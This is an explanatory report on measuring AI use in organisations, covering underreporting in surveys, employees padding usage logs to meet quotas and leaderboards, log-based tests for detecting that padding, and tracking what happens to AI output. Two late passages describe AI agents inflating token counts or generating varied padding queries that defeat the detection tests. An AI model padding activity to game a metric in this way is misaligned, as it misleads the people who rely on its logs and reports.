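People who won't admit to something may still say that others do it, so surveys can ask them about other people as well as themselves. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, did this with 338 university students because existing surveys of AI use in the same setting disagreed by up to 40 percentage points. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Other students who were shown these results mostly explained the gap by saying that people don't want to admit to using AI.

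In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas argues that the true rate is much closer to 90%, but accepts that the team had no record of what students actually did. But students may overestimate how much their peers use AI, since people often misjudge what is normal in their own group. The wording of the question, which Imas describes as being about a representative friend, could also produce a gap without anyone lying. If 60% of students use AI, then a typical student uses it, and 90% of respondents could correctly say so.

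Survey questions about colleagues can also mislead, because one careless person in an open-plan office could account for a dozen reports. In the Melbourne study, 47% of employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. A deployer would do better to ask how many of the ten people on a handler's team used an outside AI tool last month, though handlers may not know.

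Imas expects the gap to reverse where employers encourage AI, so that people say they use it more than their colleagues do. A deployer could check for this by asking staff how much they use the approved tool and how much their colleagues do. The answers would give some evidence of the bias's likely direction, but not its size.

### The list experiment

A *list experiment* asks people how many statements on a list are true of them, without asking which ones. Suppose a large insurer randomly divides 1,000 claims handlers into two groups of 500. The first group gets three harmless statements about the past month, such as "I worked from home" and "I attended a training course". The second group gets the same three plus a fourth, "I used an AI tool other than the company's on a claim". A handler in the second group who answers "two" does not reveal whether the fourth statement is one of them.

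Because chance decides who gets which list, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. Any difference between the averages estimates the share of handlers for whom the fourth statement is true. If the first group averages 1.9, the second averages 2.3, and the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers) is about 1 in each:

- **Estimate** = 2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4, or 40% of handlers.
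- **Standard error** = √(1²/500 + 1²/500) ≈ 0.063.
- **95% interval** = 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or roughly 28% to 52%.

The list experiment protects privacy but is much less precise than a direct question. If all 1,000 handlers answered a direct question honestly and 40% said yes, the interval would be about 37% to 43%. The list experiment would need nearly 17 times as many people to match that. With 100 handlers in each group, its interval would be about 12% to 68%, which is too wide to guide most decisions.

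Using harmless statements that nearly everyone answers the same way makes the counts vary less, which improves the estimate somewhat. A standard deviation of 0.7 would narrow the insurer's interval to about 31% to 49%. But a handler for whom all four statements are true has to answer "four", which reveals that the sensitive one is true. Designers therefore include harmless statements that are unlikely to be true together, such as working from home all month and attending every meeting in person.

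The method also assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others and that people count honestly. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and the method did worse than direct questions in both. Among the Ugandan businesses, about 18% of reports of tax evasion were false under the list format, compared with 5% under direct questioning, apparently because some respondents misunderstood the task. In a study of voter turnout, people seem to have given a plausible number without working through the list.

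Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and estimated that almost three times as many cheated with AI as admitted it when asked directly. Concealment is a plausible explanation, but the study had no records of what the students did, so some of the difference could come from miscounting.

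### What one deployer can learn

Published averages are a poor guide to AI use in a particular workforce. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that fewer than half of workers had adopted generative AI in most of the occupations and tasks where people use it, so people doing very similar work differ considerably in whether they use it. Within one organisation, Verì found that the share of people reporting frequent AI use ranged from one in five in one team to five in seven in another, though one person can change the result a lot in groups that small. Verì cautions that the counts describe only the people interviewed, not the whole organisation.

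Another problem with a deployer's own survey is that it usually counts people, while log coverage depends on the amount of work. Suppose the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims are divided equally among 100 handlers, and 40 of them say they used an outside AI tool last month. They could have used it on as few as 40 claims (one each) or as many as 4,000 (all of theirs). If the approved tool contributed to 5,000 other claims, log coverage could be anywhere from 56% to 99%.

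Asking each handler about the last claim they closed would be more useful than asking whether they had ever used an outside tool. Handlers have less to remember, and their answers approximate a sample of claims if they close similar numbers. If the insurer discourages outside tools, the survey is more likely to underestimate their use than overestimate it. Reported use of the approved tool may be too high if managers are pushing staff to use it.

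For a deployer with a few hundred staff, the reasons people give may be the most dependable part of a survey. If ten handlers independently say that the approved tool can't read scanned documents, the insurer can check whether that's true, whatever the actual rate of shadow AI.

Repeating the survey can show a trend only if people stay equally willing to answer honestly. If the insurer disciplined someone between two surveys for using a private chatbot, fewer handlers would admit to using one in the second survey, even if none had stopped.

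## How can a log reveal usage manufactured to meet a target?

Staff who exaggerate their AI use in conversation can also inflate it in the log by opening sessions they don't need. If many people do this to reach the same target by the same date, the log will contain patterns that ordinary work rarely produces.

### Goodhart's law and the token leaderboards

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version is that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The same can happen to a usage count. When nobody minds how many requests staff make, they make them mainly because the tool might help with a task, so the count is a rough guide to how much it helps. A target gives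 staff another reason to make requests, and the count doesn't show which requests were made for which reason.

In 2026 several technology companies ran into this problem with *tokens*, the pieces of text, about four characters each, that AI models process. One Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it listed the top 250 users, gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some employees kept AI agents working for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard came down two days after The Information, a technology news site, revealed it. Meta said the employee had removed it by choice, not at the company's request. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a CIO magazine report that by September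 Meta had reduced the role of token use in employee evaluations.

Amazon staff built a similar ranking, Kirorank, around the company's AI coding tool, Kiro. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and some employees gave agents needless tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon told employees that the figures would not count in their performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that several feared managers were watching them anyway. In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, one employee admits to cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

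Amazon closed its Kirorank ranking in May 2026, saying in its official announcement that it had achieved its goal of encouraging staff to use AI. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told staff that the ranking had also created extra costs, and asked them not to use AI for its own sake.

*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to Amazon's software engineers, calls measures such as token use "deeply flawed" and warns against turning them into targets, but also says that they correlate well with the results Amazon wants. These statements can both be true because a correlation across thousands of engineers is weak evidence about any one of them, and Goodhart's law predicts that the correlation will weaken if managers start to reward the count. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo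 encourages managers to look at their lightest and heaviest AI users and check whether the heaviest are producing more. That check requires data on output as well as use.

Most of what the press knows about these leaderboards comes from employees who chose to talk to reporters. Their accounts are good evidence that staff manufactured use, but they can't show what share of total use was manufactured.

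### A mandate of 200 queries a month

Gong and colleagues could estimate this because they had the full text and time of every query at the medical-device company they studied. The company, which operates across China, built an AI assistant to search and summarise its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. It opened the assistant to all staff outside production on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of them had tried it.

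On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered these employees, about 5,000 people, to make at least 200 queries a month, or roughly ten every working day. Anyone who missed the target received a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. The assistant's interface showed each employee a running total.

The order brought in many new users. By the end of April 46% of staff had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. About four in ten had still never made a query, despite the threat of a fine. Gong and colleagues then examined how the others had reached their totals, using four tests that another deployer could apply to its own log.

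### Bunching at the target

Economists developed the study of *bunching* largely to analyse taxpayers. When a tax rate jumps at a certain income, some people adjust what they earn or report so that they end up at the threshold, and an unusual number of incomes pile up there. The same approach works for a usage target:

- **Excess at the target** = monthly totals observed at the target − monthly totals expected there if no target existed.

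Economists call the expected number the *counterfactual*. It can't be observed, but a common way to estimate it is to leave out the totals near the target, fit a smooth curve to the rest and read off the curve's height at the target.

Suppose the insurer requires each of its 100 claims handlers to open 80 sessions a month. Over a year it collects 1,200 monthly totals. If 156 of them are exactly 80, and the curve predicts 12, the excess is 144, or 12% of all the totals.

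The excess counts people who hit the target rather than the sessions they faked. A handler who added one empty session to 79 real ones adds as much to the excess as a handler who opened 80 empty ones. If all 144 totals were padded, the handlers could have opened anywhere from 144 to 11,520 empty sessions. Bunching is therefore better at showing that staff are aiming at the target than at measuring how much of the log is false.

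At the medical-device company, 12% of monthly totals were exactly 200 queries, excluding employees who made none that month, and 95% were 220 or lower. The 95% includes everyone who fell short of the target, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that few people went far beyond the target.

Gong and colleagues report this spike without estimating how the totals would otherwise have been distributed, but that hardly matters for a spike this large. If 95% of the totals had fallen evenly between 1 and 220, less than 0.5% would have landed on any one number.

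A smaller spike would need more careful interpretation. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) shows that different combinations of counterfactual assumptions and response strengths can fit the same observed data exactly. Some spikes have nothing to do with a target. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2019) found that wages in administrative records cluster at round numbers. An employee watching a running total might likewise stop at 200 because it is a round number.

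One solution is to compare people who face different thresholds. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) describes how another group or period can supply the missing counterfactual. The company created such a comparison by accident when some branches cut the target to 100 and others didn't. The spike stayed near 200 in each branch until that branch cut its target, then moved towards 100. A liking for round numbers can't explain why the spike moved at different times in different branches.

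Usage totals bunch together only when staff aim at a number they all know. A leaderboard gives them no such number, since each person is trying to beat everyone else. Staff can also aim at a number that changes. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes developers at Salesforce who look up their colleagues' AI spending and then spend enough to come in slightly above average. Their totals would not bunch at a fixed figure, so an analyst would have to compare each person's total with their colleagues' average at the time.

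### The rush before the deadline

A monthly target also affects when people use the tool. In a month of about 20 working days, steady use would put roughly 5% of the month's queries on each day. At the medical-device company, each day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3%, while each of the last few working days accounted for 7% or 8%.

Some work, such as sales reports and invoices, does pile up at the end of the month. A deployer can check for this by comparing the number of sessions each day with the number of eligible tasks. If the insurer's sessions double in the last week of the month while claims arrive at their usual rate, a heavier workload doesn't explain the increase.

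An employee who manufactures ten queries every morning wouldn't cause a surge, and neither would one who spreads them out after learning that the employer looks for a rush. A flat pattern is therefore not good evidence that nobody is filling a quota, although a surge is good evidence that many people are.

### Repeated and off-task queries

The other two tests use the text of the queries. The first looks for exact repeats within one employee's month. It is easy to run and involves no judgement about the content, but it also counts honest retries and useful requests that someone sends regularly, such as a salesperson's standard question before each customer visit. It misses prompts with one word changed, and it misses prompts that colleagues share because it checks each employee's queries separately.

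To judge relevance, Gong and colleagues used an AI model as a classifier. The model read each query along with the employee's position, department and branch and the company's line of business. It didn't know the date, the target in force or the employee's sales, so these couldn't influence its answers. It sorted queries into three groups:

- **Clearly work-related**, such as how to plan a trial batch for a new production line.
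- **Generic or weakly work-related**, such as a question about a spreadsheet. Only about 3% of queries fell into this group.
- **Personal or off-task**, such as a request for a groom's wedding speech, or a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

Three people then sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries in the same way, so that the researchers could compare the model's labels with the majority human view. They measured the match with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the fact that two labellers will sometimes agree by luck:

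- **Kappa** = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means the labellers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. The model scored 0.815. If chance would produce agreement on 60% of queries, for example, that score would mean they agreed on about 93%. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring groups, especially the two work-related ones, which the researchers combined in their main results, so the model was probably better at separating work from non-work than the score suggests.

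A high kappa shows that the model applied the definitions much as people did. It can't show that the queries helped anyone, because the human labellers saw only the same text and job details as the model. The definitions also counted a single technical term as clearly work-related if it belonged to the employee's field, so someone could have typed in one product name after another and had them all counted as work.

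A Microsoft engineer described more convincing padding to Gergely. To avoid appearing to use too little AI, the engineer asked an AI tool questions that the company's documentation already answered and had it prototype features that the engineer never intended to build. Almost any classifier would label those requests as work, and so would most people. In contrast, Meta engineers said the waste at the top of their leaderboard was obvious to anyone who read the prompts. Reading the prompts may therefore catch only careless padding.

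Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task, but the rate of manufactured use could be higher or lower. Some of those queries were honest retries, and some employees will have asked off-task questions, such as ones about dinner, because they wanted the answers. The remaining 69% could include plausible questions that nobody needed to ask. The researchers also couldn't see whether employees used the answers, so 69% is not an estimate of log validity. It is an upper bound if the repeated and off-task queries contributed nothing to the work.

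### What happened when the target fell

Three months after the order, branches reported that staff found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to produce. Headquarters cut the target to 100 in July 2025, without first looking at what staff had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local managers disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

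Under the lower target, 18% of queries were repeated or off-task, down from 31%, and the month-end rush was smaller. More people also went well past the target. A quarter of active employees made over 110 queries, whereas only 5% had made over 220 under the old target. But 11% still stopped at exactly 100, the new target.

These figures alone can't show that the lower target caused the improvement. Staff might have been finding better uses for the assistant anyway. Gong and colleagues dealt with this by comparing branches that had switched with branches that hadn't, in the same months. Suppose queries per employee fall from 100 to 65 in a branch that switches, and from 100 to 94 in one that doesn't. The second branch suggests that six of the lost queries would have gone anyway, so the lower target accounts for the other 29. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Applied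 to all the branches at once, it becomes a regression:

- **An employee's queries in a month** = that employee's usual level + the effect of that month across the company + β × (1 if the branch has switched, 0 if not) + unexplained variation.

The estimate of β is the average effect of the lower target. The researchers ran the same regression on different kinds of query and, for sales staff, on sales. The intervals below come from a method suited to data with few branches.

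| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.69 | −42.93 to −16.91 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −25.97 | −33.07 to −18.99 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.72 | −14.23 to 7.48 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Total use fell by 30% of its average level, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The change in work-related queries was small enough to be due to chance, but the estimate is imprecise, so the lower target could have reduced them by as many as 14 per employee each month.

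The method assumes that both sets of branches would have followed the same trend if none had switched. The evidence for this is fairly good, because their trends had not been diverging before the change and the researchers could not predict when a branch would switch from its size or its earlier AI use. The branches that switched had been making more queries beforehand, 88 per employee a month against 67, but with only 42 branches a gap of that size could be chance. Allowing each branch its own trend over time raises the estimated loss of work-related queries to 8.68 a month and lowers the share of the total fall that comes from repeated or off-task queries from 90% to 73%.

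### Relaxing a target as a test

Cutting the target is informative because it changed the pressure on staff without changing the assistant. The lower target gave staff little reason to stop making queries that helped them, but it let them make fewer of the queries they had been making to reach 200. The queries that disappeared are therefore the ones staff had been making because of the higher target.

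This avoids some problems with the other tests. An analyst doesn't have to decide whether one employee's repeated prompt was an honest retry, because honest retries should continue at about the same rate after the cut. The test can also work without anyone reading what staff wrote. Total use fell by almost a third, which a simple count of queries would have shown. A deployer would still need other evidence to tell whether the queries that disappeared had been useful.

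The insurer could run a cleaner version by choosing half of its teams at random and dropping their target for two months. The random choice would remove the worry that managers who relax a target early differ in other ways. If handlers on those teams went from 80 sessions a month to 60 while the rest stayed at 80, the target had accounted for about a quarter of their logged sessions. If they also relied on as many drafts as before, the insurer could conclude that the missing sessions had mostly been for show.

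Lowering a target reveals only the manufactured use that depended on the difference between the old target and the new one. At the medical-device company, the employees who stopped at exactly 100 were probably still filling a quota. A cut can also discourage real use if staff take it as a sign that management has lost interest in the tool. That doesn't seem to have happened there, since first use rose slightly in the months around the change.

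Differences between employees also expose a weakness in the content test. Gong and colleagues looked separately at people who had made between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target. After the cut, these people made about 59 fewer queries a month, including about 20 that the researchers counted as work-related. Everyone else made about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries and 14 more work-related ones, so their totals barely changed.

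Many of the 20 queries a month that people near the old target stopped making seem more likely to have been padding that looked like work than useful queries. These employees' totals had shown that they were aiming at the target, and their colleagues' work-related use rose over the same period. If they were padding, the 31% figure understates how much of the old activity was for show.

### How far to trust the rise in sales

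The rise in sales deserves more scrutiny than it has received. If it holds up, it would matter a great deal to an employer, because it would mean that the old target was doing measurable harm as well as cluttering the log. The researchers could observe sales for more than 500 employees, but in only eight branches. The result held when they left out any one branch, but something else that happened in a few of them could still have affected it.

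The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In the same data, each additional repeated or off-task query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. Sales staff each made about 28 fewer of these queries a month after the cut, which would predict a sales gain of roughly 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated effect. Saved time doesn't obviously account for the rest, since at two minutes a query, each salesperson would have gained about an hour a month.

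Gong and colleagues suggest that the end-of-month rush may have crowded out sales work, so that hour could have been worth more than most. Their data can't distinguish this from the other explanations. The direction of the sales result is plausible and the interval excludes zero, but an employer shouldn't expect a 7% gain from relaxing its own target. The evidence that the target produced low-value queries is much stronger, because it comes from all 42 branches and is supported by several tests.

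### Where the tests may fail

This example is one company with a fixed target, a fine and an assistant that staff used by typing questions. Other companies' arrangements differ, which affects which tests will work. A deployer that sets a minimum number of sessions should expect bunching and a rush before the deadline. One that ranks its staff should expect neither, and would learn more by asking the heaviest users what they had produced. According to Gergely, Shopify's head of engineering asks the people who spend the most on AI what they are using it for.

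Counting tokens instead of queries adds a difficulty, because staff can inflate the count during a real task. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with AI models playing the employees. Instructions to keep the interaction going more than doubled token use on software repairs but barely changed the success rate. Such a session has a real task, relevant prompts and a finished product, so none of the tests above would detect it.

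Agents could make manufactured use easier to produce and harder to detect. The medical-device employees had to invent their own questions, and many clearly ran out of ideas. An agent could write 200 different questions about medical devices and send them at a steady pace through the month, which would defeat the tests for duplicates, timing and content. Relaxing the target and checking whether use falls might still work, but less reliably, since an employee who has automated the padding has little reason to switch it off. No study has tried these methods on staff who manufacture use with agents, although the reports from Meta and Amazon suggest that some staff already do this.

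Even when the tests work well, they are better for judging a target than for judging a person, because the patterns are convincing only when hundreds of people show them.

### The case for a mandate

The same study contains some of the best evidence for usage targets. The assistant appears to have been useful. In the researchers' example, a salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could do in 10 minutes what took 40 to 60 minutes by hand. Yet only about one employee in seven tried the assistant in its first month. Gil Luria, a technology analyst who spoke to Roytburg, argues that most people won't change how they work unless something gives them a reason to.

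In the month after the order, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, twice as many as in the month before. Every branch received the order at once, so nobody can say how many would have started without it. Some surely would have, since the tool was only a month old. But such a large increase immediately after the threat of a fine is hard to explain by curiosity alone.

Getting employees to try a tool once is a modest achievement, and the target that did so also lowered the quality of the company's data. Employees who had used the assistant before it was required also cut back after the target fell, by about 53 queries a month, of which about 38 were repeated or off-task. Before the mandate, their queries had been the company's best evidence of what the assistant was good for. The target led them to pad their use as well, so the log became less informative about the most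 willing users at the same time as it began to include everyone else.

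## Can a log show whether the tool's output was used?

Usage counts can mislead even when nobody inflates them, because the usual ones don't record what happened to the output. Seat counts show how many people the deployer has bought licences for. A login shows that someone opened the tool, and a query shows that they asked it for something. A token count measures how much text the model processed, which depends on how the tool works as well as on what the person wanted.

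### What token use measured at JetBrains

JetBrains, which makes programming software, is a good place to test a usage count because it had set its engineers no usage target. It routes its coding agents through an internal gateway, which records the time, model and token count of every call but not what the call was for. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* matched five weeks of these records from summer 2026 to the same engineers' commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a shared codebase. The study began with 584 engineers working on one of the company's main products. The gateway had no record of 178 of them using an agent, and the analysis covered 404 of the others.

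The researchers sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, they compared a heavy week (the 90th percentile of token use) with a light one (the 10th percentile). Engineers used 39 to 240 times as many tokens in the heavy week, although the number of commits was similar.

Engineers differ in their roles and habits, so the researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with that engineer's other weeks. They estimated how commits rose with tokens:

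- **Change in commits** = (change in tokens)^0.13

A week with twice an engineer's usual token use had about 9% more commits (2^0.13 ≈ 1.09; 95% interval roughly 2% to 25%). A week with twice the usual commits had about 20% more token use. If token use rose in proportion to commits, both figures would be 100%.

Commits are a rough measure of work, which could make the relationship look weaker than it is. Correcting for this with lines of code raised the 20% to about 40%, which is still far from proportional. Delayed output doesn't explain the gap either, because the link between tokens and commits was strongest on the same day and disappeared after about four working days.

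Token use depended much more on the engineer than on output. In the researchers' sample, differences between engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly tokens, while measures of output explained only 13% of an engineer's week-to-week variation. Token use also depended on the model. After a new model arrived during the study, weeks in which engineers used only that model had about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. A deployer's usage figures could jump after such a release even if its staff were working exactly as before.

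### Why unexplained spending isn't proof of waste

The researchers also estimated how much token use was unrelated to the week's commits. Their lower bound was 3%, the share of tokens used in heavy-use weeks when an engineer made no commits. For an upper bound, they fitted curves to the relationship between tokens and commits and used them to predict token use in a week without commits. The two best-fitting curves attributed 39% and 42% of all tokens to this baseline. A curve that fitted badly gave 89%, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve.

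"Up to two fifths" is therefore an upper limit. It includes tokens an engineer uses just to have an agent running, tokens behind commits the engineer wrote by hand, and tokens used on work that doesn't end in a commit.

A company survey suggests that such work is common. In 167 evaluations, technical staff listed what they had used one of the two main coding agents for that week. Of these evaluations, 89% included a use other than coding, such as data analysis (52%), research (44%) or planning (39%). For example, an engineer might spend a morning using an agent to compare two designs and have good reason to build neither.

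The survey also contains evidence of waste. Of 67 written answers about how people had lost time, 49% described wrong or poor-quality output. When asked what value the week's tasks had produced, 59% chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value", which could describe either useful exploration or a dead end. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match answers to token records to work out how much spending went on each. About 16% of employees took part, all voluntarily.

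The 178 engineers with no recorded use are just as hard to interpret. The gateway doesn't meter chatbots or other assistants, so some of them may have used AI every day. In the seven weeks before the token data began, they made a median of 65 commits, compared with 52 for the metered engineers, though that gap could be chance. A manager who treated everyone missing from the log as a non-user could have misjudged up to 30% of the engineers in the study.

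Some companies divide token cost by output instead. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for the software research programme DORA, Conaway (2026) recommends tracking the cost of each accepted change and how often code needs reworking. The JetBrains results suggest that cost per change would make engineers look more efficient in any busy week, because a week with twice the commits used only about 1.2 times the tokens, or 40% fewer per commit. The rework rate is more useful here because it reflects what happened to the code afterwards.

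### Four ways to count a scribe's users

Usage is easier to compare with workload when the work can be counted. A doctor's visit normally produces one note, so a hospital can count how many notes its AI scribe helped to write. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville switched on a scribe for over 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025. By the end of March, the hospital could report several different usage figures.

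| What the hospital counted | Result | What the figure hides |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with access | Over 2,400 | Whether they had tried the scribe |
| Clinicians who had ever used it | 1,223, about half | How many tried it once and gave up |
| Clinicians who had used it in the past 30 days | 1,032 | Whether they used it for one visit or a hundred |
| Visit notes that used it, in the last week | 20.1% | How use varied between clinicians, and how much of each draft survived |

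The last figure is the most informative because its denominator includes notes by clinicians who never used the scribe. But it also includes visits in which clinicians couldn't have used the scribe, which required, for example, an iPhone or iPad and the patient's consent to a recording.

Other hospitals report higher shares, partly because they leave more people out. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 125 clinicians at the University of Chicago used a scribe in 48.3% of their visits. Those clinicians had volunteered for a pilot, and the researchers excluded volunteers who never used the scribe. The Cleveland Clinic's 70%, noted earlier, leaves out light users. The clinic's figure for people who had ever used the scribe also depends on who is counted. It was 84% of trained clinicians but 79% of all eligible ones,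 according to data from Merlino and colleagues. The 20%, 48% and 70% figures therefore can't be used to rank the three hospitals.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In Chicago, the middle half of clinicians used the scribe in anywhere from 18% to 80% of their visits. Median time on notes fell by 3.7 minutes per appointment among the heaviest quarter of users and did not change among the lightest quarter. The heaviest users chose to rely on the scribe and had been spending longer on notes beforehand, so the scribe may not account for the whole drop.

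### Why clinicians stopped

At Vanderbilt, some clinicians had never tried the scribe because they didn't know about it, lacked time to set it up or had an Android phone. Those who stopped using it or used it only sometimes had different reasons. Editing the draft could take longer than writing a note as usual, and some drafts were wordy or wrong. Some clinicians thought the scribe couldn't handle patients with several complicated problems, and others usually copied text forward from an earlier note, which the scribe didn't support. Wright and colleagues don't say how common each reason was.

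*Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 598 British general practitioners, of whom 40% were using a scribe and another 23% had stopped. Among the 136 who had stopped, the most common reasons were a lack of support from their practice (32%) and worries about legal liability (28%). The scribe was no longer available to 18%, and only 10% said they had seen too little benefit. The sample was younger and more male than the profession, so these percentages may not hold for all GPs.

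All these people look the same in a usage log. A deployer that assumed they had stopped because the drafts were poor might spend a year improving the drafts, when most of these people wanted legal advice or a better-supported system.

### What to record for each task

A more useful log would track each task from arrival to result. JetBrains' researchers recommend recording which task each session served. Young proposes recording the "disposition" of each output, which would add what the person did with it. For the insurer's claims tool, this approach suggests seven signals.

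| Signal | What it reveals | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Count of eligible claims | How much work never reached the tool | Whether handlers did that work by hand or with another AI tool |
| Claim number attached to each session | Which claim the session was for, and whether it was a repeat | Whether the session helped |
| Draft opened | Which drafts nobody looked at | Whether the handler read an opened draft |
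| Draft accepted, edited or discarded | The handler's first decision | Whether the decision was right, or final |
| Share of the draft in the filed result | How much of the wording survived | Ideas the handler used in different words |
| Time from opening to approval | Approvals too quick for a full reading | Whether a slow approval involved any reading |
| Optional reason for declining | Faults the insurer can look into | Reasons the handler would rather not give |

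In the insurer's month of 10,000 claims, handlers relied on 5,000 drafts, discarded 1,000 and opened 2,000 sessions only to raise their usage count. Suppose they never opened the drafts from those 2,000 sessions. The log would then record 8,000 drafts requested, 6,000 opened and 5,000 carried into the claim file. The insurer could calculate the log validity of 62.5% instead of guessing it. If it tracked drafts only as far as being opened, it would get 75%. If handlers learned to open every draft they requested, the count of opened drafts would no longer exclude the padding.

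For the first three signals, the insurer mainly has to connect systems it already has, using the claim number to match each session to the case record. The handler has to supply the reason for declining, so answering should be optional and take one click. Without that reason, a deployer may know only that the tool went unused, as in the hospital pilot where clinicians left the scribe off in 2,697 visits. The answers will be incomplete, because handlers in a hurry will skip the question and nobody is likely to choose "I used ChatGPT" if the company forbids it. But if ten people choose "the tool couldn't read the scan", that is useful information even if a thousand others chose nothing.

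### Acceptance is only the first decision

Coding tools have the longest experience of recording what people do with AI output. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines the standard measure:

- **Acceptance rate** = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

A programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the tab key. Rejection is harder to define. The same paper counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the programmer does something such as pressing escape or clicking elsewhere. If the programmer keeps typing, they may have disliked the suggestion or never noticed it. A claims tool has the same problem when a handler leaves a draft open and writes the assessment in another window.

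Even when people deliberately accept a suggestion, they may edit it within seconds. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a coding assistant that logged what 55 first-year students did with each one-line suggestion. On average, a student pressed tab and left the suggestion alone about 17 times, and pressed tab and immediately edited it about 18 times. A count of tab presses would therefore have been about twice the number of suggestions that students accepted and left alone. It would also have missed the suggestions that students typed out by hand instead of pressing tab. This was less common, but over half the students did it at least once.

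*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) traced 5,831 accepted completions from more than 1,100 working programmers, who abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. Most completions ended up either almost intact or completely gone, so an average retention rate would describe very few of them. The study included only code whose later edits the researchers could follow, so the abandonment rate for all accepted code may differ.

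How much of an AI's output people keep also depends on what they are producing. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, reanalysed recordings of people who wrote stories, essays and short programs with AI suggestions. Writers kept 93% of the characters the AI inserted. Programmers kept 14% of accepted code suggestions intact and discarded 62%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a code suggestion no longer counted as intact if any part of it was changed. Still, the gap is large, and one plausible explanation is that faulty code fails when someone runs it, while prose has no equivalent test.

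The writers may have been too trusting, or they may have chosen well. Davalos and Zhang accept both readings. The writers were picking short suggestions that they could judge at a glance, whereas the insurer's tool writes prose. Still, the result suggests that the insurer shouldn't assume high retention means the drafts are good. Handlers might keep nine tenths of a draft because it was good or because nothing forced them to check it.

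### When code survives, and when it doesn't need to

Coding agents write much longer passages than autocomplete tools, and users also discard much of what they write. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of the code that agents produced, about 59% reached a commit, people deleted about 30%, and the agents or their users rewrote most of the remainder.

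The share was higher, at 65%, in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better output or less scrutiny. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because they found that code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per committed line as code that people wrote themselves. The tasks may have differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weaker review, but it does show that a deployer can't use retention as a measure of quality.

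Low retention can be equally misleading. In a quarter of the sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves, and the agent helped in other ways, such as explaining existing code or finding bugs. A claims handler might similarly use a draft to spot a missing document, then write the assessment from scratch. That use should count under the definition of log validity, but a measure of surviving text would score it as zero.

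Tracking output for longer requires more choices about how to measure it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined 854,139 lines of code that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. Earlier studies disagreed about whether programmers change AI-written code sooner than human-written code, so the researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis. They varied, for example, whether renaming something counted as a change and whether they compared code across projects or only within each project.

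For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, the result depended on these choices. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis showed that programmers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together, and when the researchers accounted for that, only three versions still showed a difference. No version showed a difference when they compared code within projects. The results varied less for agents that worked under closer human supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot. Their code tended to last longer than human code, and the choices mostly affected how much longer.

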